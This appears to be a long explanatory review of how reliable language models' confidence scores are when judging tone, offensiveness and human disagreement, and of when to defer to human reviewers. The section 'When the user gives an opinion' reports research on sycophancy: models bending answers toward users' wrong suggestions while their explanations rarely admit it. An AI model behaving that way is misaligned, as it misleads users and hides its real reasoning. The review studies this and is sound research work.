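Researchers who label texts with a language model often discard low-confidence labels, hoping the rest will be more accurate. Wang and colleagues tried this on minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets US interest rates. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from 2018 to 2020 on a scale from "dovish" (favouring lower rates) to "hawkish" (favouring higher ones). For each day, the researchers subtracted the number of dovish sentences from the number of hawkish ones and divided by the total. They then estimated how much this balance rises with the change in consumer prices.

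With human labels, the slope was 0.0855. With all of GPT-5-nano's ratings it was 0.0477, which is 44% too low, and with only the ratings whose confidence was above 90 it was 0.0261, which is 69% too low. Consumer prices explained 70% of the variation with human labels, 64% with all of the model's ratings, and 40% with only the high-confidence ones. The slope from the high-confidence ratings still had a t-statistic of 4.8, well above the usual significance threshold of about 2, so a researcher without human labels would have had little reason to suspect that it was too low.

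The case doesn't show why the filter did harm. The confident ratings may have been wrong more often than the others, or they may have been accurate but covered an unrepresentative set of sentences. Comparing the ratings with human labels for the filtered sentences alone would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The result also comes from only one set of documents and one threshold. Still, a florist who used only confident ratings to test whether late deliveries make customers ruder could underestimate the effect in the same way.

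### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If a model's confidence is off by a regular amount, a developer can try to correct it with a formula. This is called recalibration, and it requires a set of texts with human ratings. Two common formulas work on the log-odds of a score s, which is log(s/(1 − s)):

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

temperature scaling: new log-odds = old log-odds / T

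The developer picks the a and b, or the T, that make the new scores best fit the human ratings. (This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls a model's randomness.) A stated confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. A larger T brings the score closer to 50% but never below it. Platt scaling can bring it below 50% because of b. With a = 1 and b = −4.2, the 90% becomes 12%.

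Platt scaling was among the methods that caused the bunching of scores that Wang and colleagues call "resolution collapse". They conclude that temperature scaling is "strictly superior" because it preserves the ranking of cases. They also write that Platt scaling has disproportionately high Brier scores. Their own results contradict this. Platt scaling had the lower average Brier score for all 16 combinations of model and signal that they recalibrated. These are the figures for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence:

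| Confidence score | Politeness: calibration error | Politeness: Brier score | Formality: calibration error | Formality: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.690 | 0.592 | 0.431 | 0.418 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.011 | 0.105 | 0.029 | 0.240 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.382 | 0.251 | 0.112 | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling also has no advantage over Platt scaling in preserving the ranking of scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. Platt scaling is such a function whenever its slope, a, is above zero.

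Temperature scaling also seems to have collapsed the model's confidence scores, in this case to about 50%. Its Brier score of 0.251 on both constructs is almost exactly what a score of 50% on every rating would earn. This would happen if the model was very overconfident and usually wrong, because temperature scaling cannot lower a high score below 50%. If all the scores did end up near 50%, the calibration error of 0.382 on politeness means that about 12% of the ratings were right. (88% would also fit, but the model's stated confidence would then have averaged about 19%, which is implausible.) The same calculation for formality gives about 39%.

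A calibrated score that is the same for every judgement can't help a system choose which cases to hand over. If a model is right with probability p and every judgement gets the score p, the Brier score is p × (1 − p). For politeness, with a success rate of 12%, that is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106, and Platt scaling achieved 0.105. For formality, with a success rate of 39%, it is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.238, and Platt scaling achieved 0.240. The recalibrated scores were therefore hardly more informative than the average success rate. If every draft at the florist's scores about 12%, any threshold hands over either all of them or none. The 12% still gives the florist a reason not to rely on this model's politeness ratings at that tolerance.

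The success rates also help to explain why GPT-5-mini's calibration differed so much between constructs. Adding the calibration error to the success rate gives an average stated confidence of about 81% for politeness and 82% for formality. The Brier score on offensiveness, 0.167, is close to the score for a model whose stated confidence is always 79% and whose answers are right 79% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't publish the average confidence, so this is an inference, but these figures suggest that the model's stated confidence was around 80% whatever the construct. If so, it looked well calibrated on offensiveness mainly because about 80% of its answers there were right.

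The BERT classifier that Wang and colleagues propose as a remedy has a related weakness. Its calibration error was lower than that of GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, at 0.106 versus 0.365 on politeness and 0.175 versus 0.384 on formality. But its Brier scores were 0.249 and 0.260, about the same as always predicting 50%.

A correction fitted to one task can also fail on another. Afrin and Shihab asked 13 models to judge whether answers were correct on eight tasks, such as mathematics, summarising and writing code. They then tested corrections fitted on one task by applying them to another, in 1,176 transfers. Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task. The two corrections also use different formulas, so the labelled examples may not explain the whole difference. Each test used only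 24 items, and none of the tasks was about tone.

Afrin and Shihab's proof that some labels are unavoidable is more general. Suppose the assistant gives 80% confidence to every judgement on two new kinds of letter, and is right 75% of the time on one kind and 25% on the other. The scores look the same, so without human ratings a developer must apply the same correction to both. Any single corrected score will be at least 25 points off for one of them. The proof shows that some pair of cases like this exists for every method that uses no labels from the new task. A florist who wants reliable confidence scores for condolence letters therefore needs people to rate some condolence letters.

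### Harder questions and reworded prompts

A model whose confidence stays high whatever the task will look worse as questions get harder. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found this pattern in small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions and worded each prompt in five ways. Their main confidence results cover five models.

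On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, these models were right between 16% and 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities, so stated confidence was high even when those probabilities were spread out. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not remove the gap. On easier tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better calibrated. Overconfidence was therefore mainly a problem on difficult questions, where a system would most need a warning.

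Sometimes a model gave no usable confidence score. With one paraphrased prompt, the researchers could extract a score from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about film reviews. With other wordings, the same model met their minimum of 80% readable replies in 12 of 15 tests. A developer who averaged over all the prompts would see a middling figure and could miss that one prompt had failed almost completely.

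Two developers could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's confidence is reliable, without either making a mistake, because they define token probability differently. One definition uses the raw probability that the model writes a given label, and the other divides that probability by the combined probability of all the valid labels. Karmakar and Chatterjee applied both definitions to the same replies from Mistral-7B about film reviews. The calibration error was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 after the division. That difference was exceptional, but the average difference across all their tests was still 0.149.

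### When the user gives an opinion

People often tell a model what they think before asking for its judgement. The florist's customer might write, "I'm sure he'd have laughed." Models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy.

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested how sycophancy affects models' confidence. Some questions had factual answers. Others asked a model to read an unfinished conversation and forecast its outcome, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. These forecasts are closer to judgements of tone because the outcomes depend partly on the speakers' feelings. The researchers added a suggested answer to each prompt and varied how often the suggestion was right.

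When every suggestion was wrong, accuracy on the forecasts fell by 21 percentage points for Qwen2 72B and by 38 to 45 points for three other models. On the factual questions it fell by 7 to 20 points. Only 1.5% of the written explanations that the researchers examined mentioned that the answer depended on the suggestion.

The answers got worse, but the confidence scores did not. After Platt scaling, the Brier score on the forecasts improved by 0.04 to 0.10 when every suggestion was wrong, and by 0.12 to 0.13 when every suggestion was right. Sicilia and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence estimates are generally robust to users' suggestions.

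That is probably too generous, because much of the improvement could come from the drop in accuracy alone. If wrong suggestions cut a model's accuracy from 50% to 20% and recalibration lowers every confidence score to match, the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16, although the confidence scores still don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Sicilia and colleagues also report the Brier skill score, which removes this effect by measuring the percentage improvement over always reporting the average accuracy. For token probabilities on the forecasts, it ranged from −0.2% to 1.4%, so they were at best slightly better than reporting the average.

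Their remedy is a version of Platt scaling called SyRoUP, which learns separate values of a and b for each kind of user message: no suggestion, a plain suggestion, one with "20% sure" attached and one with "80% sure". On the same forecasts, it raised the skill score to between 2% and 7%. SyRoUP helped when the users' confidence was well calibrated, but the results were inconclusive when it wasn't. To use it, a developer needs past cases with known outcomes for every kind of message.

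Training that rewards sycophancy may also affect a model's confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded the small model Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model shifted towards overconfidence, but the change was not statistically significant.

These experiments count any shift towards a wrong suggestion as a failure, but a user's opinion about tone is often good evidence. The customer knows better than the model whether her father would have laughed, so if she says a joke suits her, the assistant should become more confident that it does. A similar remark from the employee who wrote the joke deserves less weight. A correction like SyRoUP would therefore have to account for who is speaking as well as how sure they sound.

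### When high confidence did help

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave models a profile of a real person and asked them to predict which of two answers that person would choose and to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. The table shows how often GPT-4, then a leading model, matched the person's actual choice when its certainty was above or below 80.

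| Questions | Right at high certainty | Right at low certainty | Share with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: preferences between chatbot replies | 90% | 70% | 12% |
| OpinionQA: answers to opinion surveys | 80% | 60% | 16% |
| Empathic Conversations: reactions to upsetting news | 4 of 4 | 59% | 1% |

The gain of 20 percentage points is large, but it applied to only about one case in seven. GPT-4 was almost never certain about the reactions to upsetting news, the cases closest to the florist's problem. That was appropriate, since it was right only 59% of the time and guessing would give 50%.

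GPT-4's certainty also fell when information was missing. When the researchers replaced each person's full profile for the opinion surveys with only their religion, the number of high-certainty answers dropped from 480 to 10. A system that lacks context about its reader needs to lower its certainty in the same way.

Weaker models did less well. On the surveys, GPT-3.5 was right 57% of the time when its certainty was high and 58% when it was low. People were not clearly better than GPT-4. On 300 survey questions, panels of three outsiders were right 63% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62% of the time. When they rated their certainty as high, the panels were right in 30 of 42 cases and GPT-4 in 38 of 48, but there were too few cases to establish a difference.

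*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another subjective task, deciding which of two stories is more like a third. A model rated its confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. Its choices matched people's 92.8% of the time in the 69 cases it rated 5, but agreement was at about chance level in those it rated 2 or 3. The paper warns that keeping only the 5s would probably favour easier cases, which is one of the ways the filter on the central bank's minutes could have gone wrong.

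These results conflict with the audit by Wang and colleagues less than they seem to. Choosing between two options is easier than landing within a few points of a human average, and it avoids any mismatch between rating scales. Brier scores can also fail to reveal a small group of trustworthy answers. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right 73% of the time overall, so reporting 73% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.199. Reporting 90% for the high-certainty answers and 70% for the rest would improve it only to 0.195. The recalibrated politeness scores could therefore hide a few trustworthy ratings. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC or the accuracy of the most confident ratings, either of which would help settle this.

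### Would stronger models do better?

The audit's models were small or cheap, and the best current models might have more reliable confidence. Some strong models already do well at this on factual and reasoning questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physical situations, exact words in well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. A model that guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

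Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, which suggests that the audit may understate how well current models perform because it used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite was one of the most recent, but it scored worse than Google's previous generation.

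The top models also erred in different directions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical situations and exact words. A system that defers when confidence is low would send too many of Opus's correct answers to a person and let many of Flash-Lite's mistakes through.

None of these questions concerned tone, and each had one correct answer. For politeness or formality, the usual target is an average of several people's ratings, and even a model that answers factual questions well may not predict how a particular panel used its scale. The ratings in the audit came mainly from English texts. Dong and colleagues also worked mostly with English data, and they caution that models may do worse when a profile carries cultural associations they handle badly. GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 0.077 for offensiveness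 but 0.780 for hate speech, so a strong result on trivia or mathematics is weak evidence that a model's confidence about condolence letters is reliable. A developer who wants to rely on a newer model's confidence about tone should first compare it with human ratings of the texts the system will handle.

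## Can a model tell when people would disagree?

Suppose the florist's assistant drafts a wry reply to the bereaved customer and is 95% confident that it is fitting. Even if that figure is well calibrated, it may mean only that most people would probably accept the reply. The florist would also want to know whether nearly everyone would accept it or only 60 people in 100, with the other 40 disliking it.

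Calibration is separate from the ability to predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree. In Baan and colleagues' example, by contrast, a model that reported the same split exactly was measured as badly calibrated. Training on majority labels encourages models to be certain about texts that divide people, because those texts get the same labels as texts on which everybody agrees.

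### Texts that split their readers

Satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language often divide people because the words suggest one judgement and the writer's likely intent another. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives examples from comments that people rated 0 (not offensive), 1 (maybe) or 2 (offensive). A joke about Donald Trump enjoying April Fools' Day, when fake news is acceptable, got a 0 from three raters and a 2 from the other three. A comment telling men not to call their girlfriends insulting names got three 0s and two 2s, probably because it repeats the insults. Even if a model were very sure of its verdict on either comment, about half the raters would disagree with it.

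A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Whether a post uses a slur this way depends largely on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal. Annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) judged how posts reclaimed three slurs, and their agreement on the n-word was barely above chance, at 0.05. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, reports that toxicity classifiers are more prone to misclassify examples containing reclaimed slurs. Coded language causes the opposite problem, because a phrase that sounds harmless to outsiders can be an insult to people who know the code.

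Experienced moderators have similar disputes. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million decisions from 24 Reddit forums, mostly political or controversial ones. About one decision in seven was part of a dispute, where one moderator approved a comment and another removed it. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, which makes sense because trolling depends on what the writer meant. Almost half of the disputes involved a bot, so not all of them were differences of opinion between people. For example, one bot removed a friendly comment because its filter for racist words caught "europoor".

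Language models did worse on the cases people disputed. The best of six models, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 score of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and 0.51 on cases they had disputed among themselves. Macro-F1 gives approvals and removals equal weight, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

### Confidence and the share of people who object

A system could use a model's confidence to find texts that people disagree about if the model were less confident on those texts. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether this is the case on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. The sample includes extra contested comments because most ordinary comments are plainly harmless.

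The model is a commercial product that Yadav anonymises as "System One". It returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $25 per million comments. Yadav asked it whether each comment was toxic and compared its probability with the share of raters who said yes.

The model greatly overstated how many people would object. In ordinary traffic, comments that it rated 0.97 toxic averaged only 0.49 among people. This average doesn't show that each comment split its raters, since a mixture of comments that everyone called toxic and comments that no one did would give the same figure. Yadav therefore also measured disagreement on each comment with binary entropy:

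H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. Entropy is 0 when all the raters agree and 1 when they split evenly.

Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the highest entropy as contested and tested whether the model was less sure about them. The model's own confidence separated contested comments from the rest with an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is again chance. If the florist's assistant behaved like this, she would find no more of the replies that divide customers by reviewing its least confident judgements than by picking replies at random.

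The model's answers typically varied by less than one percentage point over five repeats, so asking it again would have shown nearly perfect agreement across samples, even on contested comments.

### Six smaller questions

Along with the main question, Yadav asked the model about six facets of toxicity that Civil Comments also records, such as insults and threats. The product charges nothing for output, so the extra questions cost very little. This gave two uncertainty scores for each comment:

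own uncertainty = 1 − |2p − 1|

facet uncertainty = the average of H(p) over the six facets

The model gave the sarcastic comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 0.96 probability of being toxic. Its uncertainty, calculated as 1 − |2p − 1| where p is that probability, was 0.08. But only 59% of raters called the comment toxic, which is an entropy of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

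Yadav says the facet answers for comments like this were themselves split, but doesn't list them. The table uses made-up answers to show the calculation.

| Facet | Model's probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Obscenity | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Attack on identity | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Threat | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.61 |

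With these answers, the facet uncertainty is 0.61 even though the model is almost certain that the comment is toxic. The score is high when several of the six answers are close to 0.5. Yadav calls it "decomposition-spread", but it doesn't measure how much the answers differ from each other. If the model gave 0.98 for insult and 0.02 for everything else, the answers would differ widely, but the score would be only 0.14.

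Facet uncertainty detected contested comments much better than the model's own confidence did:

| Signal | AUROC for contested comments |
|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.46 |
| Three questions about cues | 0.52 |
| Confidence of a simple classifier trained on these comments | 0.70 |
| Six facets | 0.75 |

The three cue questions were whether a comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person. The model gave the "functioning brain" comment 0.96 for sarcasm, but people can agree that a comment is sarcastic and still disagree about whether it is toxic. Every possible set of three facets did better than the three cues, so the smaller number of questions doesn't explain the poor result.

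A florist who copied the method would therefore need to ask whether a reply has faults that customers might object to, such as being flippant, cold or overfamiliar. Asking whether the reply contains a joke would probably not be enough. The study did not test such questions on tone.

### Where the facet method fails

The improvement was much smaller when Yadav compared several models on the same 435 comments, half of which most raters had called toxic. The table shows how well each model's scores detected the contested comments.

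| Model | Own confidence | Six facets |
|---|---|---|
| System One | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| Detoxify, version trained on Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 |

The facets improved detection by only 0.045 for System One and 0.082 for gpt-oss-120b, and they made it worse for all three specialist classifiers. For a developer who already has a good toxicity classifier, the classifier's own confidence is the better signal. Perspective and one version of Detoxify had an advantage because they had been trained on Civil Comments. The original Detoxify had not, and the facets didn't help it either.

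For System One, the improvement on the full set was 0.29, more than six times as large, although only the selection of comments had changed. Facet uncertainty may partly separate plainly harmless comments from everything else. A harmless comment gets a probability near 0 on every facet, so its entropy is low, while a plainly toxic one can still leave the model unsure whether it is also obscene or threatening. The method would then look worse in a sample with fewer harmless comments. Yadav doesn't test this explanation. A simple check would be to measure how well the model's toxicity probability alone detects contested comments.

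The method also failed on 7,599 comments from another collection, rated for hate speech instead of toxicity, with an AUROC of 0.52. Yadav attributes this to the six facets no longer matching what people disagreed about. If so, a developer has to choose new questions for each task and check them against human ratings.

The study also has only one author, and other researchers can't easily repeat the audit because the product is anonymised. The comparison with 14 frontier models used just 56 comments and tested how well the models matched the majority, so it doesn't show whether they can detect disagreement. System One had an AUROC of 0.83 for matching the majority, compared with 0.91 for the best model. Thirteen of the 14 differences were not statistically significant, but a test with 56 comments could miss a fairly large difference. The comparison also can't support the abstract's claim that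 the strongest language models don't need the facet method, because Yadav asked each frontier model for a single toxicity probability.

### Disagreement and the cost of mistakes

One reason to involve a human reviewer is to find the comments that divide people. Another is to avoid serious mistakes, and System One's own confidence was the better signal for that.

Yadav's main example assigns a penalty of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to a human review. It uses the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. If raters split evenly, removing the comment has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as a review, so a review has no advantage on the most contested comments. If one rater in six called the comment toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected penalty of about 0.83, so a review lowers the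 penalty by about 0.33.

Yadav ranked the comments by each signal, sent the most uncertain ones for review, and averaged the loss over every level of coverage (the share of comments not sent for review). The average loss was 0.546 with random selection and would have been 0.417 with perfect selection. Selecting by the model's own confidence gave 0.504, about a third of the way from random to perfect. Selecting by facet uncertainty gave 0.542, hardly better than random.

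The model's confidence did well here partly by accident. System One overstates toxicity so much that when it gives a probability of 50%, only about 24% of people object, which is fairly close to the one in six at which a review reduces the cost most. When Yadav corrected the probabilities and sent the comments closest to a true 50% for review, the cost rose to 0.554, worse than random selection. With corrected probabilities, a developer has to account for the costs directly when choosing comments. Yadav tried this too, and it did about as well as using the original confidence.

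The result held for 12 of the 15 combinations of error penalties that Yadav tried. Facet uncertainty did better only when leaving up a toxic comment was penalized just twice as heavily as removing a harmless one. A system meant both to find contested texts and to avoid heavily penalized mistakes therefore needs a separate score for each purpose.

### Asking how many people would object

A developer can also ask a model directly how people's opinions would split. The florist's prompt could ask how many customers out of 100 would find a reply unsuitable, instead of asking whether the reply is suitable.

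Ni and colleagues tested whether models could predict disagreement among annotators about hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. They either asked a model to estimate the share of annotators who would choose a label, or asked it for the most likely label ten times and used the share of answers naming that label as the estimate. Asking for the share directly matched human disagreement more closely in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. Repeated sampling was usually better at finding the majority label, so the best method depends on whether a system needs to predict disagreement or the majority label.

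The estimates were still poor on texts where between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. Ordinary models that reasoned step by step misjudged that share by an average of 19 to 24 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, although the prompts didn't reveal that all of these texts were contested.

Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did better than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons on these texts. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases and found that the reasoning models usually reasoned as if all annotators would apply the instructions the same way. The evidence that this kind of training does harm is mixed, however. When the prompts contained no examples, the reasoning models' average estimates were more accurate on four of the five datasets than those of ordinary models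 that answered immediately. They were about 2 to 5 points less accurate than those of ordinary models that reasoned step by step. The tests used DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

Reasoning seems more useful when the prompt names a point of view. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) asked models to judge political tweets from assigned viewpoints, such as conservative or progressive. Larger reasoning models were more consistent and responded more to the assigned viewpoint. A model can change its verdict for each viewpoint and still misjudge how many people hold that viewpoint, so this finding is compatible with the other result.

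Small models trained on human ratings often predict disagreement better than prompted language models do. On hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for DeBERTa, a small text classifier, and 0.46 for the best language model in Ni and colleagues' main comparison. When people judged which of two chatbot replies was better, however, the correlation was 0.02 for DeBERTa and 0.23 for the best language model. Training a small model also requires thousands of texts with several ratings each, which a small business such as a florist is unlikely to have.

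Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models to predict the spread of ratings for offensiveness, hate speech and toxicity. Their predictions had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual spread. To distinguish opposed camps from mild differences, they also defined an opposition index:

opposition index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

"Low", "middle" and "high" are the shares of raters who chose each part of the scale. The April Fools' joke scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum, and the comment that repeats insults scores 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If all the raters had chosen "maybe", the index would be 0. The models underestimated the sharpest splits most, predicting only about 0.4 for texts with a true index near 1. Such texts were rare in the training data, and with only a few raters per text, one careless answer can look like a real split. Some disagreement also comes from the raters'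 own beliefs, which no model can infer from the text.

### When prompts or models give different answers

If a model's answer changes when the prompt is reworded, this can help identify some texts that people would disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most of the models' answers varied more across prompts when human coders had disagreed about the text. Mistral was the main exception. Its answers varied less on those texts, so a developer would have to check whether the pattern holds for each model.

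Another option is to compare two different models. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and had them label posts that Bluesky had already moderated. When the labels differed, two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" also allowed as answers.

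The researchers often disagreed too. Their agreement was 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the researchers preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choices among the four options. They agreed more often, in 60% of these cases, about which model had better supported its decision with the policy. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it, so each model could support its label with a real rule.

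Disagreement between two models may therefore be a useful sign that people would disagree too, although two models can confidently make the same mistake. The evidence is limited because both judges had written the study and were not professional moderators. They also saw each post without the conversation around it, so some of their disagreement may come from missing context.

### Differences between cultures

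Two customers may react differently to the same joke because they come from societies with different norms. Language models seem to estimate the norms of some societies fairly well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models estimated American norms more accurately than most human participants did. The 2026 study tested whether models can also estimate how norms differ between societies.

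In a survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated every society's average ratings. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Prompting in local languages raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12.

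When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. A florist's assistant without information about where a customer lives may therefore apply something close to the model's version of American manners. These results compare national averages, so they don't show whether the models can predict disagreement within one country.

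Averaging over all raters can also hide a group that strongly objects. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, divided raters into four groups by the values common in their countries. One comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. Among raters from countries that emphasize self-expression, all five from more traditional countries called it offensive, but none of the eight from more secular countries did. A majority vote of these 13 would have labeled the comment not offensive.

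Saakyan and colleagues found that in most of the collections they examined, about 10% of items were probably considered unsafe by exactly one group. This figure is rough because their method needs only three raters per group, and its formula can count an item when two of three raters in one group object and nobody in the others does. When they required stronger evidence, the share fell to about 3%.

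Language models could not reliably predict each group's judgement, so the researchers advise against using them to replace raters from different cultures. A small model trained on human ratings was somewhat useful for choosing which comments those raters should see first. It scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of contested comments it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Flagging every comment would have scored about 0.67. Contested comments made up half of the test set but only 11% of the original collection, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms in ordinary use.

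## How low must confidence fall before a case is handed over?

The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the effort of a check. The assistant would save the florist little time if she checked every draft, but her customers would find the mistakes if she checked none.

### The basic rule

Suppose a reply with a misjudged tone costs the florist 20 minutes, because she has to phone the customer and apologise, and checking a draft costs her 5 minutes. Assume for now that a check always catches a mistake. If the assistant is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

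sending the draft = (1 − p) × 20 minutes

checking it first = 5 minutes

Checking is cheaper when (1 − p) × 20 is more than 5, which happens when p is below 75%. In general:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the florist could count in money instead of minutes.

| Cost of a check, if an error costs 20 minutes | Threshold |
|---|---|
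| 1 minute | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 25% |

A confidence threshold of 75% marks the riskiest draft worth sending unchecked. Most of the other drafts sent should be safer, so fewer than a quarter of the replies should be wrong.

The rule depends on the assistant's true chance of being right, but the system has only a confidence score. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in the score raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it further. If the assistant is overconfident by 15 points, a draft with a true 65% chance of being safe scores 80%. The system sends it and loses 7 minutes on average, when a check would have taken 5. Underconfidence also wastes time. If the assistant is underconfident by 15 points, a draft with a true 85% chance of being safe scores 70%, so the florist spends 5 minutes checking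 it when sending it would have lost 3 on average.

If she knew that the assistant was always overconfident by 15 points, she could fully correct for it by raising the threshold to 90%. But the bias varies from task to task, as the audit of models' confidence about tone showed.

### Two kinds of mistake

An offensive reply usually does more harm than a bland one. Suppose the assistant can send its wry draft as written or soften it by removing the joke. Sending an offensive draft costs 10, softening an acceptable one costs 4, and a review costs 1. If q is the probability that the draft is offensive, the expected costs are:

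send = 10 × q

soften = 4 × (1 − q)

review = 1

| Probability of offence | Send | Soften | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Send |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1 | Review |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1 | Review |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1 | Soften |

The system should escalate a draft for review when q, the probability that the draft is offensive, is between 0.10 and 0.75. Below that range, sending the draft has a lower expected loss than a review, and above it, softening the draft does. The assistant therefore needs to be 90% sure that a draft is acceptable before sending it, but only 75% sure that it is offensive before softening it.

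*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that a single threshold can't express this difference. With a threshold of 75% for both verdicts, the assistant would send a draft with a 20% chance of giving offence, at an expected cost of 2 instead of 1. With a threshold of 90% for both, the florist would review drafts that the assistant could have softened at a lower expected cost.

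If a review costs 3, no draft is worth escalating. Sending costs less than 3 when q is below 0.30, and softening costs less than 3 when q is above 0.25, so at least one of them is always cheaper than a review. The hardest case is where sending and softening cost the same:

10 × q = 4 × (1 − q), so q = 4/14 = 0.29

Either choice then has an expected loss of 2.86, the most a review can be worth. If the two errors carry losses of a and b, this maximum is a × b / (a + b), which is half the loss from one error when a and b are equal.

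In Yadav's moderation example, the same calculation shows that a review is worthwhile when the probability that a comment is toxic is between 0.10 and 0.50.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The idea of penalizing a refusal to decide goes back to Chow (1957), which assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings by machines that read characters. Chow (1970) is the usual reference for what researchers now call Chow's rule. In its simplest form, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of c. For a yes-or-no question, the machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and rejects the case otherwise.

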